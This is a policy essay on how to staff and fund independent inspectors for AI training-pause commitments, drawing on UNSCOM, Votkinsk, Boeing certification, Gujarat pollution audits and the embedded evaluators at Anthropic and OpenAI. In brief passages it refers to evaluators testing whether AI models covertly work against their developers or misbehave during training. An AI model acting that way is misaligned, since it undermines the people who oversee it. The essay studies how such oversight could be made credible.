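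A second inspector at the same site is a stronger check, though it costs another salary. In an early report, the NRC called it the best way to reduce the risk of lost objectivity. Canada's nuclear regulator told GAO that it had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without forced moves and had found no case of lost objectivity. That is reassuring, but the regulator may have found none because it didn't look very hard. Two inspectors who share an office for years can also develop the same blind spots.

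Staggered postings reduce that danger. If two inspectors each stay for five years and one is replaced every two and a half, the site always has one inspector with at least two and a half years there and one with less. The newcomer learns from the veteran and can also question things the veteran has come to accept. *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2016), by Lucija Muehlenbachs, Stefan Staubli and Mark Cohen, offers some support for working in teams. It found that adding an inspector to a team visiting offshore oil platforms led to more severe sanctions.

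If the budget allows only one inspector, overlapping successive inspectors preserves knowledge but does little for independence. The NRC lets a new resident inspector at a reactor arrive up to 12 months before the old one leaves. At plants that make nuclear fuel, the usual overlap is about three months, according to NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026). The old inspector may pass on favorable opinions of the operator along with passwords and cable maps, so the new inspector should recheck some of the old one's closed cases before the two discuss them.

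Surprise visits by a second team come closest to the arrangement that Agarwal and colleagues studied. The team should come from another office and have no continuing relationship with the site. It can be effective by rechecking only a sample of the resident's work. Suppose a resident closes 100 discrepancies in a year and should have pursued five of them. A team that rechecks 20 at random has about a 68 percent chance of including at least one of the five, though it must still recognize the mistake. Because the resident knows about the rechecks, they may also make fewer of these mistakes. The timing of the visits should also be unpredictable. The NRC requires at least 50 hours of inspection a year at each reactor site during nights, weekends and holidays, and tells inspectors to avoid a regular pattern.

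Having staff away from the site review the resident's findings is probably the cheapest check. At the Comptroller's office, different staff review an examination's findings before the office sends final conclusions to the bank. A bank reviewer often has to rely on an examiner's account of a conversation, but a cluster reviewer could recalculate much of the evidence from the original power readings, job records and checkpoints. The inspectorate would have to keep those files and record every discrepancy the resident opened and the reason for closing it. A reviewer would still miss anything the resident never wrote down, such as a locked room that nobody asked to see. The surprise team should therefore walk through the building before it reads the resident's notes.

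## Can inspectors be borrowed from companies, laboratories and other governments?

An inspectorate that can't afford to hire frontier specialists might borrow them through secondment. This can get around the pay cap and the loss of unvested shares, but specialists who will return to their home employer remain accountable to it in the long run.

### Who pays a borrowed inspector, and who directs the work?

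The main American law for such loans is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. According to LawAI, the agency and the lender negotiate how much of the cost the agency pays, from none to all of it. The agency directs the work. A borrowed person may lead a project but not supervise federal employees, and generally has to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as ordinary officials. A loan lasts up to two years and can be extended once, by up to two more. Either side can end it at any time.

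The Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, which include the national laboratories. It excludes for-profit companies, even public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. An inspectorate could therefore borrow a cluster engineer from Oak Ridge or a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but not an engineer from Google.

Borrowing staff can cost more than hiring them. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, has long used the Act to fill some of its permanent posts with academics. In 2013, its inspector general found that 184 borrowed staff cost about $6.7 million a year more than federal employees would have, or roughly $36,000 each. Some earned more than the federal pay cap because the foundation was paying university salaries. This helps an inspectorate, because it means borrowed staff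 can lawfully be paid above the cap.

The European Commission borrows "seconded national experts", mainly from the public administrations of EU countries. Their home employers keep paying their salaries, and the Commission adds a living allowance. These experts may take instructions only from the Commission. They normally can't represent it alone, so one could join an inspection by the EU AI Office but probably not lead it.

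In 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, advertised a post of 12 to 24 months that was open to people on loan or secondment as well as to direct recruits. It still takes people on secondment and warns that their benefits may differ from those of its own employees. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have joined on loan or secondment, or on which organisations lent them.

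Member states pay for the IAEA's "cost-free experts", but the agency directs their work. These experts mostly develop equipment, software and training, while the agency's regular staff carry out the inspections. An AI inspectorate could copy this division by having borrowed engineers build its analysis tools and design its practice exercises. The engineers would then have no part in deciding whether a particular developer had broken a promise.

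### The US Tech Force

The Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, is the US government's biggest current program for bringing in technologists temporarily. It aims to place about 1,000 early-career workers in federal agencies for up to two years. Fortune (2025) reported expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, mostly at grades 13 and 14. These workers are temporary federal employees with no other employer. The program also borrows experienced managers, who take unpaid leave from partner companies. An OPM spokesperson put their number at more than 100, according to beSpacific's *DOJ clears way for government to hire technologists*.

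Tech Force's partner companies include several that an inspectorate would have to inspect. MeriTalk lists OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among the first partners, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies train the recruits, nominate managers and have agreed to consider former Tech Force members for jobs. This may do little harm when the work is modernizing an agency's software. But OPM lists the Commerce Department, which runs the government's AI testing center, among the participating agencies. An inspector who came through the program could have been trained by a developer and have good prospects of a job there afterward.

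Tech Force hiring has been slow. OPM hoped to fill the first cohort as early as the end of March 2026, but only ten people had started work by May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The number reached about 60 in June and about 500 in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Yet Salvador and colleagues count more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. Federal officials have blamed the slow hiring on lengthy onboarding and the legal preference for veterans.

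Even so, the program is larger than its predecessors. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that an earlier drive for AI staff hired about 250 people in a year. It's less clear how well borrowing managers has gone. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reports that the first was due to start around the beginning of June, and the November figure does not count managers separately.

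Unvested shares almost prevented these loans. Section 209 of the federal criminal code forbids officials to accept outside pay for their government work, and shares that vest during a leave of absence might count as such pay. OPM called this risk an "existential challenge" for the program. In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* concluded that the shares could generally keep vesting if the company awarded them under its standard pay practices before it nominated the employee, and if it offers the same terms to staff who take comparable leave for other reasons. Awarding new shares during government service could still break the law.

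Public service would cost an engineer much less if company shares kept vesting during a leave of absence. The Anthropic engineer from the earlier comparison, halfway through vesting a four-year grant, would receive $1.78 million in salary and shares at the offer price by staying for the next two years. A federal job at the pay cap would pay $394,000 over the same period, a loss of nearly $1.4 million. If the shares kept vesting, the engineer would receive about $1.28 million while serving and lose only $500,000, at no extra cost to the government.

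However, the opinion assumes that borrowed employees will stay out of any matter affecting their home company, that the company is large, diversified and one of the agency's many contractors, and that the employee has little power to influence the agency on its behalf. An inspectorate that oversees five or six developers would be a much harder case. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, objected that people on leave may still be "beholden to an outside employer". Section 208 covers an official's outside employer as well as the official's own shares, so an engineer on leave from OpenAI generally couldn't inspect OpenAI even after selling every share.

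### Can a reserve fill a permanent post?

Two proposals would let experts keep their private jobs and work for the government only when it needed them. LawAI proposes a National AI Reserve Corps of people who already have security clearances, train together and can respond within days to a crisis such as the theft of a powerful model. Salvador and colleagues, writing for the America First Policy Institute, suggest a Tech Force Reserve, which the Pentagon could pilot with $100 million for pay and clearances.

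Both would make reservists "special government employees", a status for people an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. Reservists could keep their company salaries, even for the days they served, but they still could not handle matters that affect their employer.

LawAI treats hiring in a crisis as a fundamentally different problem from filling permanent posts, and the limits on existing emergency hiring shortcuts show why. One shortcut allows only 60 days of work a year. Another lets agencies appoint outside experts quickly, but those experts can't do the work of regular employees, so an inspectorate that already had inspectors couldn't use it to hire more. Organizations that lend staff can also recall them, and LawAI warns that they may do so in a crisis, when they need the same people themselves.

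Training is another obstacle because it uses up part of the loan. By the earlier estimates, a cluster engineer needs a 31-week course and then about nine months to learn a site, or 70 weeks in all. A frontier specialist who visits sites only for difficult cases needs just a 14-week course. The table shows how much of a loan would remain after this preparation.

| Length of loan | Resident cluster engineer | Visiting frontier specialist |
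|---|---|---|
| One year | None | 73% |
| Two years | 33% | 87% |
| Four years | 66% | 93% |

A reservist serving 130 days a year would be working half-time, so four years in the reserve would be like a two-year loan, and probably worse, because people forget things between call-ups. Reservists and short loans would make little sense for resident posts. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would help temporary technologists move into permanent posts, which would save some of the training.

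Reservists would be much more useful as visiting specialists. The ten frontier specialists in the earlier example would work about 2,200 days a year in total. Seventeen reservists could cover this if each served the full 130 days. But if their employers released them for only 30 days a year, the inspectorate would need 73, a large number when perhaps only hundreds to thousands of people have the right experience. Reservists could also help at the start of a pause, when the inspectorate would have few qualified staff, if they had already taken the course.

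### How borrowed inspectors damaged UNSCOM

The United Nations tried both borrowed inspectors and a trained reserve in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and remove Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent the commission most of its inspectors and usually kept paying them. Few people outside national weapons programs knew how to recognize a hidden one, and borrowing gave the commission that expertise within weeks.

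These UNSCOM inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. The biologists among them worked out that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, after years of denial, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. A cluster inspector would look for missing chip-hours in much the same way, by comparing supply with known uses.

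UNSCOM also needed intelligence, and this caused its worst trouble. Iraqi security units moved documents and equipment ahead of the inspectors, so from 1996 some UNSCOM teams recorded the units' radio traffic to find out how. The commission depended on the United States, Britain and Israel for equipment and analysis. The recordings could also help a government learn how Saddam Hussein's guards protected him, which was outside UNSCOM's mandate.

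In January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraq. The Post reported in March that American agents working as UNSCOM technicians had, without UNSCOM's knowledge, hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from its cameras. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspections for their own purposes, including to learn where Saddam Hussein was.

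UNSCOM had already withdrawn its inspectors in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let them return. The spying explains at most part of this, since Iraq had obstructed inspections from the beginning and had stopped cooperating that autumn. But the reports gave credibility to a complaint Iraq had been making for years, and made it much harder for other governments to defend UNSCOM. The many inspectors who had not spied also became less trusted.

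### What changed under UNMOVIC

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees, so the UN Charter barred them from taking instructions from any government. The UN paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue. Hans Blix, who led the commission, accepted tips from intelligence services but refused to give them information in return.

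UNMOVIC also trained more than 300 people from many countries in courses that lasted about a month. Most then went back to their ordinary jobs and served as a reserve that the commission could call on. Inspections resumed in November 2002, and in less than four months UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and neither did the American-led search after the 2003 invasion.

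The UN lost some expertise under the new arrangement because many of UNSCOM's most experienced inspectors did not move to UNMOVIC. Critics, including some of those inspectors, complained that the replacements knew too little about Iraq's concealment methods. Governments also had less reason to share intelligence when they got nothing back. UNMOVIC had time to train new people because Iraq kept it out for almost three years, but an AI inspectorate might have only a few weeks between an agreement and its first inspection.

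It's hard to tell how much the staffing change helped. UNMOVIC got better access than UNSCOM, but an army was gathering on Iraq's border. Saddam Hussein still accused the inspectors of intelligence work in January 2003, but this time no comparable evidence emerged to support the charge. UNMOVIC kept the trust of most governments until the invasion ended its inspections.

### Lending by the inspected company or by its rivals

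An engineer on loan from the developer under inspection would understand its clusters better than anyone else, but would later return to the managers whose conduct was in question and could tell them which logs the inspectors had read. An inspectorate can get most of the benefit by instead requiring the developer to make its engineers available to answer questions.

A rival's engineer would have nearly as much skill and no wish to protect the developer. But a few weeks of reading job records and training code could reveal how the developer divides its model among chips, how it achieves high utilization and when its next model will be ready, and the engineer would take that knowledge back to the rival. The rival would also gain if the inspector stopped the developer's training run, so others could doubt an adverse finding. Even if the engineer behaved perfectly, the developer would suspect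 a leak whenever the rival released something similar. One real leak would discredit the other inspectors too, as happened at UNSCOM.

Recusal, the usual legal remedy, keeps borrowed inspectors away from their own employer. This addresses their divided loyalty but sends them to inspect rivals, whose secrets are the most valuable to them. It can also leave few inspectors for some companies' sites. If six of ten specialists came from a developer that owned half the clusters, only the other four could work on that half. The Pentagon's existing exchange program with companies goes further, because the law behind it bars borrowed staff from seeing trade secrets that would be commercially valuable to their home employer. Under that rule, an engineer from one frontier developer could hardly inspect another. Salvador and colleagues want to extend the program to AI posts across the government, which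 could work for many posts but not for inspectors.

The inspectorate could instead borrow engineers from firms that don't train frontier models, such as software companies or trading firms with large clusters. They would have less use for a developer's secrets and no former colleagues to protect. But they would mostly lack experience of the largest training runs, so they would suit the cluster engineers' posts better than the specialists'. Their employers may also depend on AI developers for business. Dell, a Tech Force partner, sells servers for AI data centers, and a pause in training could hurt its sales. The inspectorate would have to check each lender's contracts, and check them again if the lender began training large models.

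Lending through a neutral body would work for some specialists. An engineer could leave a developer, join a national laboratory or nonprofit, and go on loan to the inspectorate after the 90 days of employment that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act requires. The laboratory could pay more than the federal cap and would offer a job outside the industry to return to. However, the engineer would have to resign from the developer and lose any unvested shares, so lending wouldn't solve the most expensive part of the recruitment problem. If the engineer only took leave from the developer, the conflict of interest would remain, and the laboratory's name on the contract would hide it. LawAI notes that foundations can pay for these loans, but a foundation whose wealth consisted of AI shares would have its own interest in what the inspectors found.

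Developers will probably ask for the right to refuse particular inspectors, whoever lends them, as countries already can with IAEA inspectors. A developer could reasonably reject someone on loan from a direct competitor, but an unlimited veto would let it reject everyone who understood its clusters. The inspectorate could require a written reason for each refusal and have an independent panel decide disputes within a few days.

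## Can contractors and independent evaluators do the inspecting?

Unlike an engineer on loan, a contractor's engineer has no home employer to return to, but the contractor wants its next contract and so has a reason to please whoever awards it. That could be a government, the inspected company or a pooled fund. In each case, the pay cap no longer directly limits inspectors' salaries, because a private firm or nonprofit sets its own.

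| Who hires the inspector | How pay avoids the public cap | Whom the inspector must please |
|---|---|---|
| A government | The contractor sets salaries and bills the agency | The agency, and any other customers of the contractor |
| The inspected company | The company pays what the market requires | The company |
| A pooled fund | The fund sets a fee, and the inspector's firm sets salaries | The managers of the fund |

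A cap still applies when contractors do the inspecting. When a US agency reimburses a contractor's costs, it normally covers no more than a fixed amount for any one employee, which was $671,000 for 2025. That is far above $445,000, the midpoint of Anthropic's salary range for infrastructure engineers. The agency also pays for overhead and profit. If these add half to each salary, ten frontier specialists at $445,000 would cost $6.7 million a year, compared with $4 million in salaries for ten officials at $400,000.

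### Contractors at a Soviet missile plant

The United States relied on contractors for one of the longest on-site inspections in arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 missile, which the Soviet Union had assembled at a plant in Votkinsk, east of Moscow. The plant went on to make the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed but whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The treaty therefore let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant's gate, day and night, to check what came out.

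Military officers from the On-Site Inspection Agency, part of the Defense Department, led the team. Most of the other members worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services. Starting in July 1988, they measured trucks and railcars that left the plant and looked inside any big enough to hold a banned missile. Later they also X-rayed missile canisters. American monitoring at the gate continued until 2009, in the later years under a second treaty.

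The officers had a real function. In March 1990, during a disagreement about the X-ray machine, Soviet officials moved three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. A contractor's technician could record the removal, but the two governments had to settle the dispute.

Hughes could not expect to sell anything to the Soviet missile industry, so it had no reason to be lenient with the plant. A firm that inspects AI clusters would probably have developers among its customers or suppliers. The government could exclude such firms, but it might then have no firms left to hire.

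Votkinsk is also a better model for technician posts than for specialist ones. Measuring a railcar resembles matching serial numbers to racks, and a government can already hire technicians for that on its ordinary pay scale. It needs help recruiting frontier specialists, whose work is mostly judgment. US procurement rules let contractors gather evidence and give advice but reserve decisions that bind the government for officials. A contractor's specialist could therefore advise that an explanation for low utilization was implausible, and an official would decide whether to act. But if nobody in the government can follow the specialist's argument, the contractor is effectively making the decision.

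The federal conflict-of-interest law that stops officials from handling matters that affect their own shares generally doesn't cover a contractor's employees. To keep an engineer with Anthropic shares from inspecting Anthropic, the agency would have to write a ban into the contract, along with any cooling-off period.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act provides a legal basis for something similar. It lets the European Commission appoint experts, who must be independent of every AI provider, to evaluate a general-purpose AI model on its behalf. The Commission can demand access for them, including to source code, and fine a developer that refuses. A separate code of practice under the Act calls for developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

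Article 92 covers evaluating models and does not expressly provide for searching a data center. Pay could also be a problem. The Commission has typically paid outside experts on its research funding panels about €450 a day, or €99,000 for 220 days. A professor might accept that for a few weeks, but it won't attract many people who run large clusters.

### How Boeing employees certified Boeing aircraft

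The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees approved designs and test results on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them, or one official for every 33 employees.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a new flight-control system reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the model's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

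In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and Boeing judged that a delay like this could be catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that several of Boeing's delegated employees, who represented the FAA, knew of the result, and it found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

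Delegation was only part of the failure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favor, and hiring more government inspectors might not have prevented that. There is also a serious case for delegation. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself, and American airlines had an excellent safety record over decades of delegation. Congress kept the system but in 2020 required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who do the delegated work and outlawed interference with them.

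An AI inspectorate will have to delegate some work to developers, who have to produce the job records and the hardware register anyway. The 737 MAX case suggests that the inspectorate should not let developers' employees decide which discrepancies to report.

### What changed when a central pool paid the auditors

The best evidence on who should pay inspectors comes from factories in Gujarat, India, that had to get yearly pollution audits from auditors they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. The researchers randomly selected 233 factories, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated a sample of the readings without warning the auditors. In the second year,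 auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did, so the auditors had missed roughly seven violators out of eight. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful when they were paid from the pool, so the difference didn't come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

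The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. A fund that paid inspectors centrally but never rechecked their work might do much less good. Gujarat also had many auditors who could take a sample from a chimney, while very few organizations can examine a frontier developer.

A second engineer can check a smokestack reading, but much of what AI evaluators study can't be checked this way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Inspecting a pause commitment is closer to the Gujarat case, because a second inspector can recount chips or recalculate a compute total to catch an inspector who ignored a violation.

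### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators began working inside AI companies in 2026. They assess models and safety practices, not data centers, but face the same questions about money, access and publication as inspectors would. Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give such a team ongoing, employee-like access. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month also pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

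EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six employees of METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessors have. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic's policy is that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially.

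METR doesn't fit any of the three arrangements neatly, because donors pay for its work. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can hire without regard to public pay scales. But it must please its donors, and it needs Anthropic to keep giving it access.

The main result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, or about 28 weeks of one person's time. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models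 for free, mostly to analyze data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing but can't check most of the reasoning.

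The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Anthropic stated in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

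A report on a pause commitment would raise the same difficulty. Nearly all the evidence that a company trained nothing above the limit would be commercially sensitive, since job records and network maps reveal how a developer trains. Letting the developer decide what to redact would be harder to justify in an inspection, because it would have a much stronger interest in hiding a violation. A public inspectorate could keep the full report and let an independent reviewer settle disputes about the public version.

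Anthropic pays its other large evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, 20 times the budget of the government's AI testing center. When it announced the investment, Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet.

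Accenture has other business with Anthropic. When the two expanded their partnership in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on Claude. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture has yearly revenue of around $70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic as a customer. The loss might hurt the managers who run the partnership more, and they work for the same firm as the evaluators.

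This arrangement conflicts with the standard that many evaluators want. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Its other conditions include access equal to that of highly privileged employees, full editorial control, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. The forum has an interest in this standard because its members are evaluators who would get the work. Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce, one of the teams now inside OpenAI, founded and chairs the forum.

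### OpenAI's four teams

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out each team's task. The terms differ, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

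| Team | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its priorities within that one run |
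| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests of model behavior | Six weeks on site; nothing published about internal-only models |

METR's task is the closest to an inspector's. Its staff can sample checkpoints and training records from a reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that is hard to distinguish from inference using outside instruments. But OpenAI and METR agreed on which run METR would examine, and an inspector would mostly need to know whether OpenAI had other runs it didn't declare.

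Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve individual Transluce staff and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Giving the full report to someone outside the company's management is sensible, but for a pause commitment the recipient should be a public authority.

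Some of the other terms would cripple an inspection. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If a technician mentioned an undeclared cluster and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal but would need other evidence to report the cluster. OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is reasonable for a security flaw, which an attacker might exploit, but a developer caught in a forbidden training run could use the time to finish it.

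### What the critics and the evaluators say

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of METR's staff evaluate models. METR's size supports Gyges's answer, since placing six people at each of five developers would take 30 of its roughly 35 staff. The 100-person inspectorate in the earlier example would be nearly three times METR's size.

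Gyges considers METR's social ties to the companies an even bigger problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The free tokens are also worth money. Gyges traces some of METR's past funding to a philanthropy whose main donors invested in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof of an understanding behind the most recent of these grants.

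Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one evaluator on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but the answer on the forum's standard checklist was still "No" because the question covers only simultaneous employment. A federal inspector in the same position would generally have had to stop working on Anthropic. Bak-Coleman also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now inside OpenAI. The forum's standard requires disclosure of a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly forbid one. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

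Evaluators have answers to some of the concerns about their ties to AI labs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR doesn't take funding from frontier labs. One lead investigator of an incident involving OpenAI's systems is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, but METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also argue that the research community has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to the work. An inspectorate would have to defend its own frontier specialists in the same way.

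METR's November report is some evidence against the strongest version of the case Gyges made two months earlier. A team that only wanted to please its hosts would be unlikely to have written that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold, or to have publicized the redactions. But the report doesn't weaken Gyges's point about authority, which is that Anthropic can remove METR from the building, while a bank can't opt out of its regulator. That difference would matter most during a pause, when the company under inspection might be losing billions of dollars.

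Critics of OpenAI's program have focused on access. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of teams and its decision to act voluntarily, but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce agrees that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the teams seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

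OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce calls its six weeks a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. These are pilots, so access that is narrow now may not stay narrow. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access and resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

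### A clearinghouse to assign and pay evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) develops a version of the pooled funding that Anthropic mentioned. It proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and act as a neutral intermediary, collecting fees from developers and assigning an auditor to each job. The memo favors accredited private auditors under government oversight partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

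This would apply Gujarat's assignment and payment rules to AI. Because the clearinghouse would award the contracts, a developer that disliked a firm's report could no longer hire a more lenient firm next time. The clearinghouse would have to add the repeat checks, for example by sending another firm to redo one inspection in five. That would raise the fieldwork cost of cluster inspections by about a fifth.

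Assignment works only if the clearinghouse has enough auditors to choose from. If there were six accredited firms and four shared investments, contracts or recent staff with a developer, the clearinghouse could only alternate between the other two. Such a shortage is plausible. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), from the Commerce Department's NTIA, reports commenters' concerns that too few people could evaluate AI systems and that auditors could become captured by the companies that hired them. The federation would use some of the money to bring new auditors into the market. Laboratories and supercomputing centers could supply some auditors for cluster work.

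A common fund would not remove every shared interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes investors in AI companies who also fund the charities that created many of the evaluators, and staff who move among all three. Bak-Coleman judges independence by whether the public would trust the result, and asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement in the oil industry. Fees from developers could replace some of the charities' money, but staff would still move among the three groups. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* would put an independent nonprofit in charge of a pooled fund and set eligibility rules for assessors, which could include limits on recent jobs and investments.

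The most obvious weakness of the federation's plan is that joining and paying the fee would be voluntary. Gujarat, by contrast, required the factories to have audits under both the old system and the new one. A developer that planned to break a pause commitment could stay out, or leave when an inspector asked for a log that would reveal the violation. To enforce a pause, the law would have to make membership compulsory and require each developer to admit whichever inspector the clearinghouse sent.
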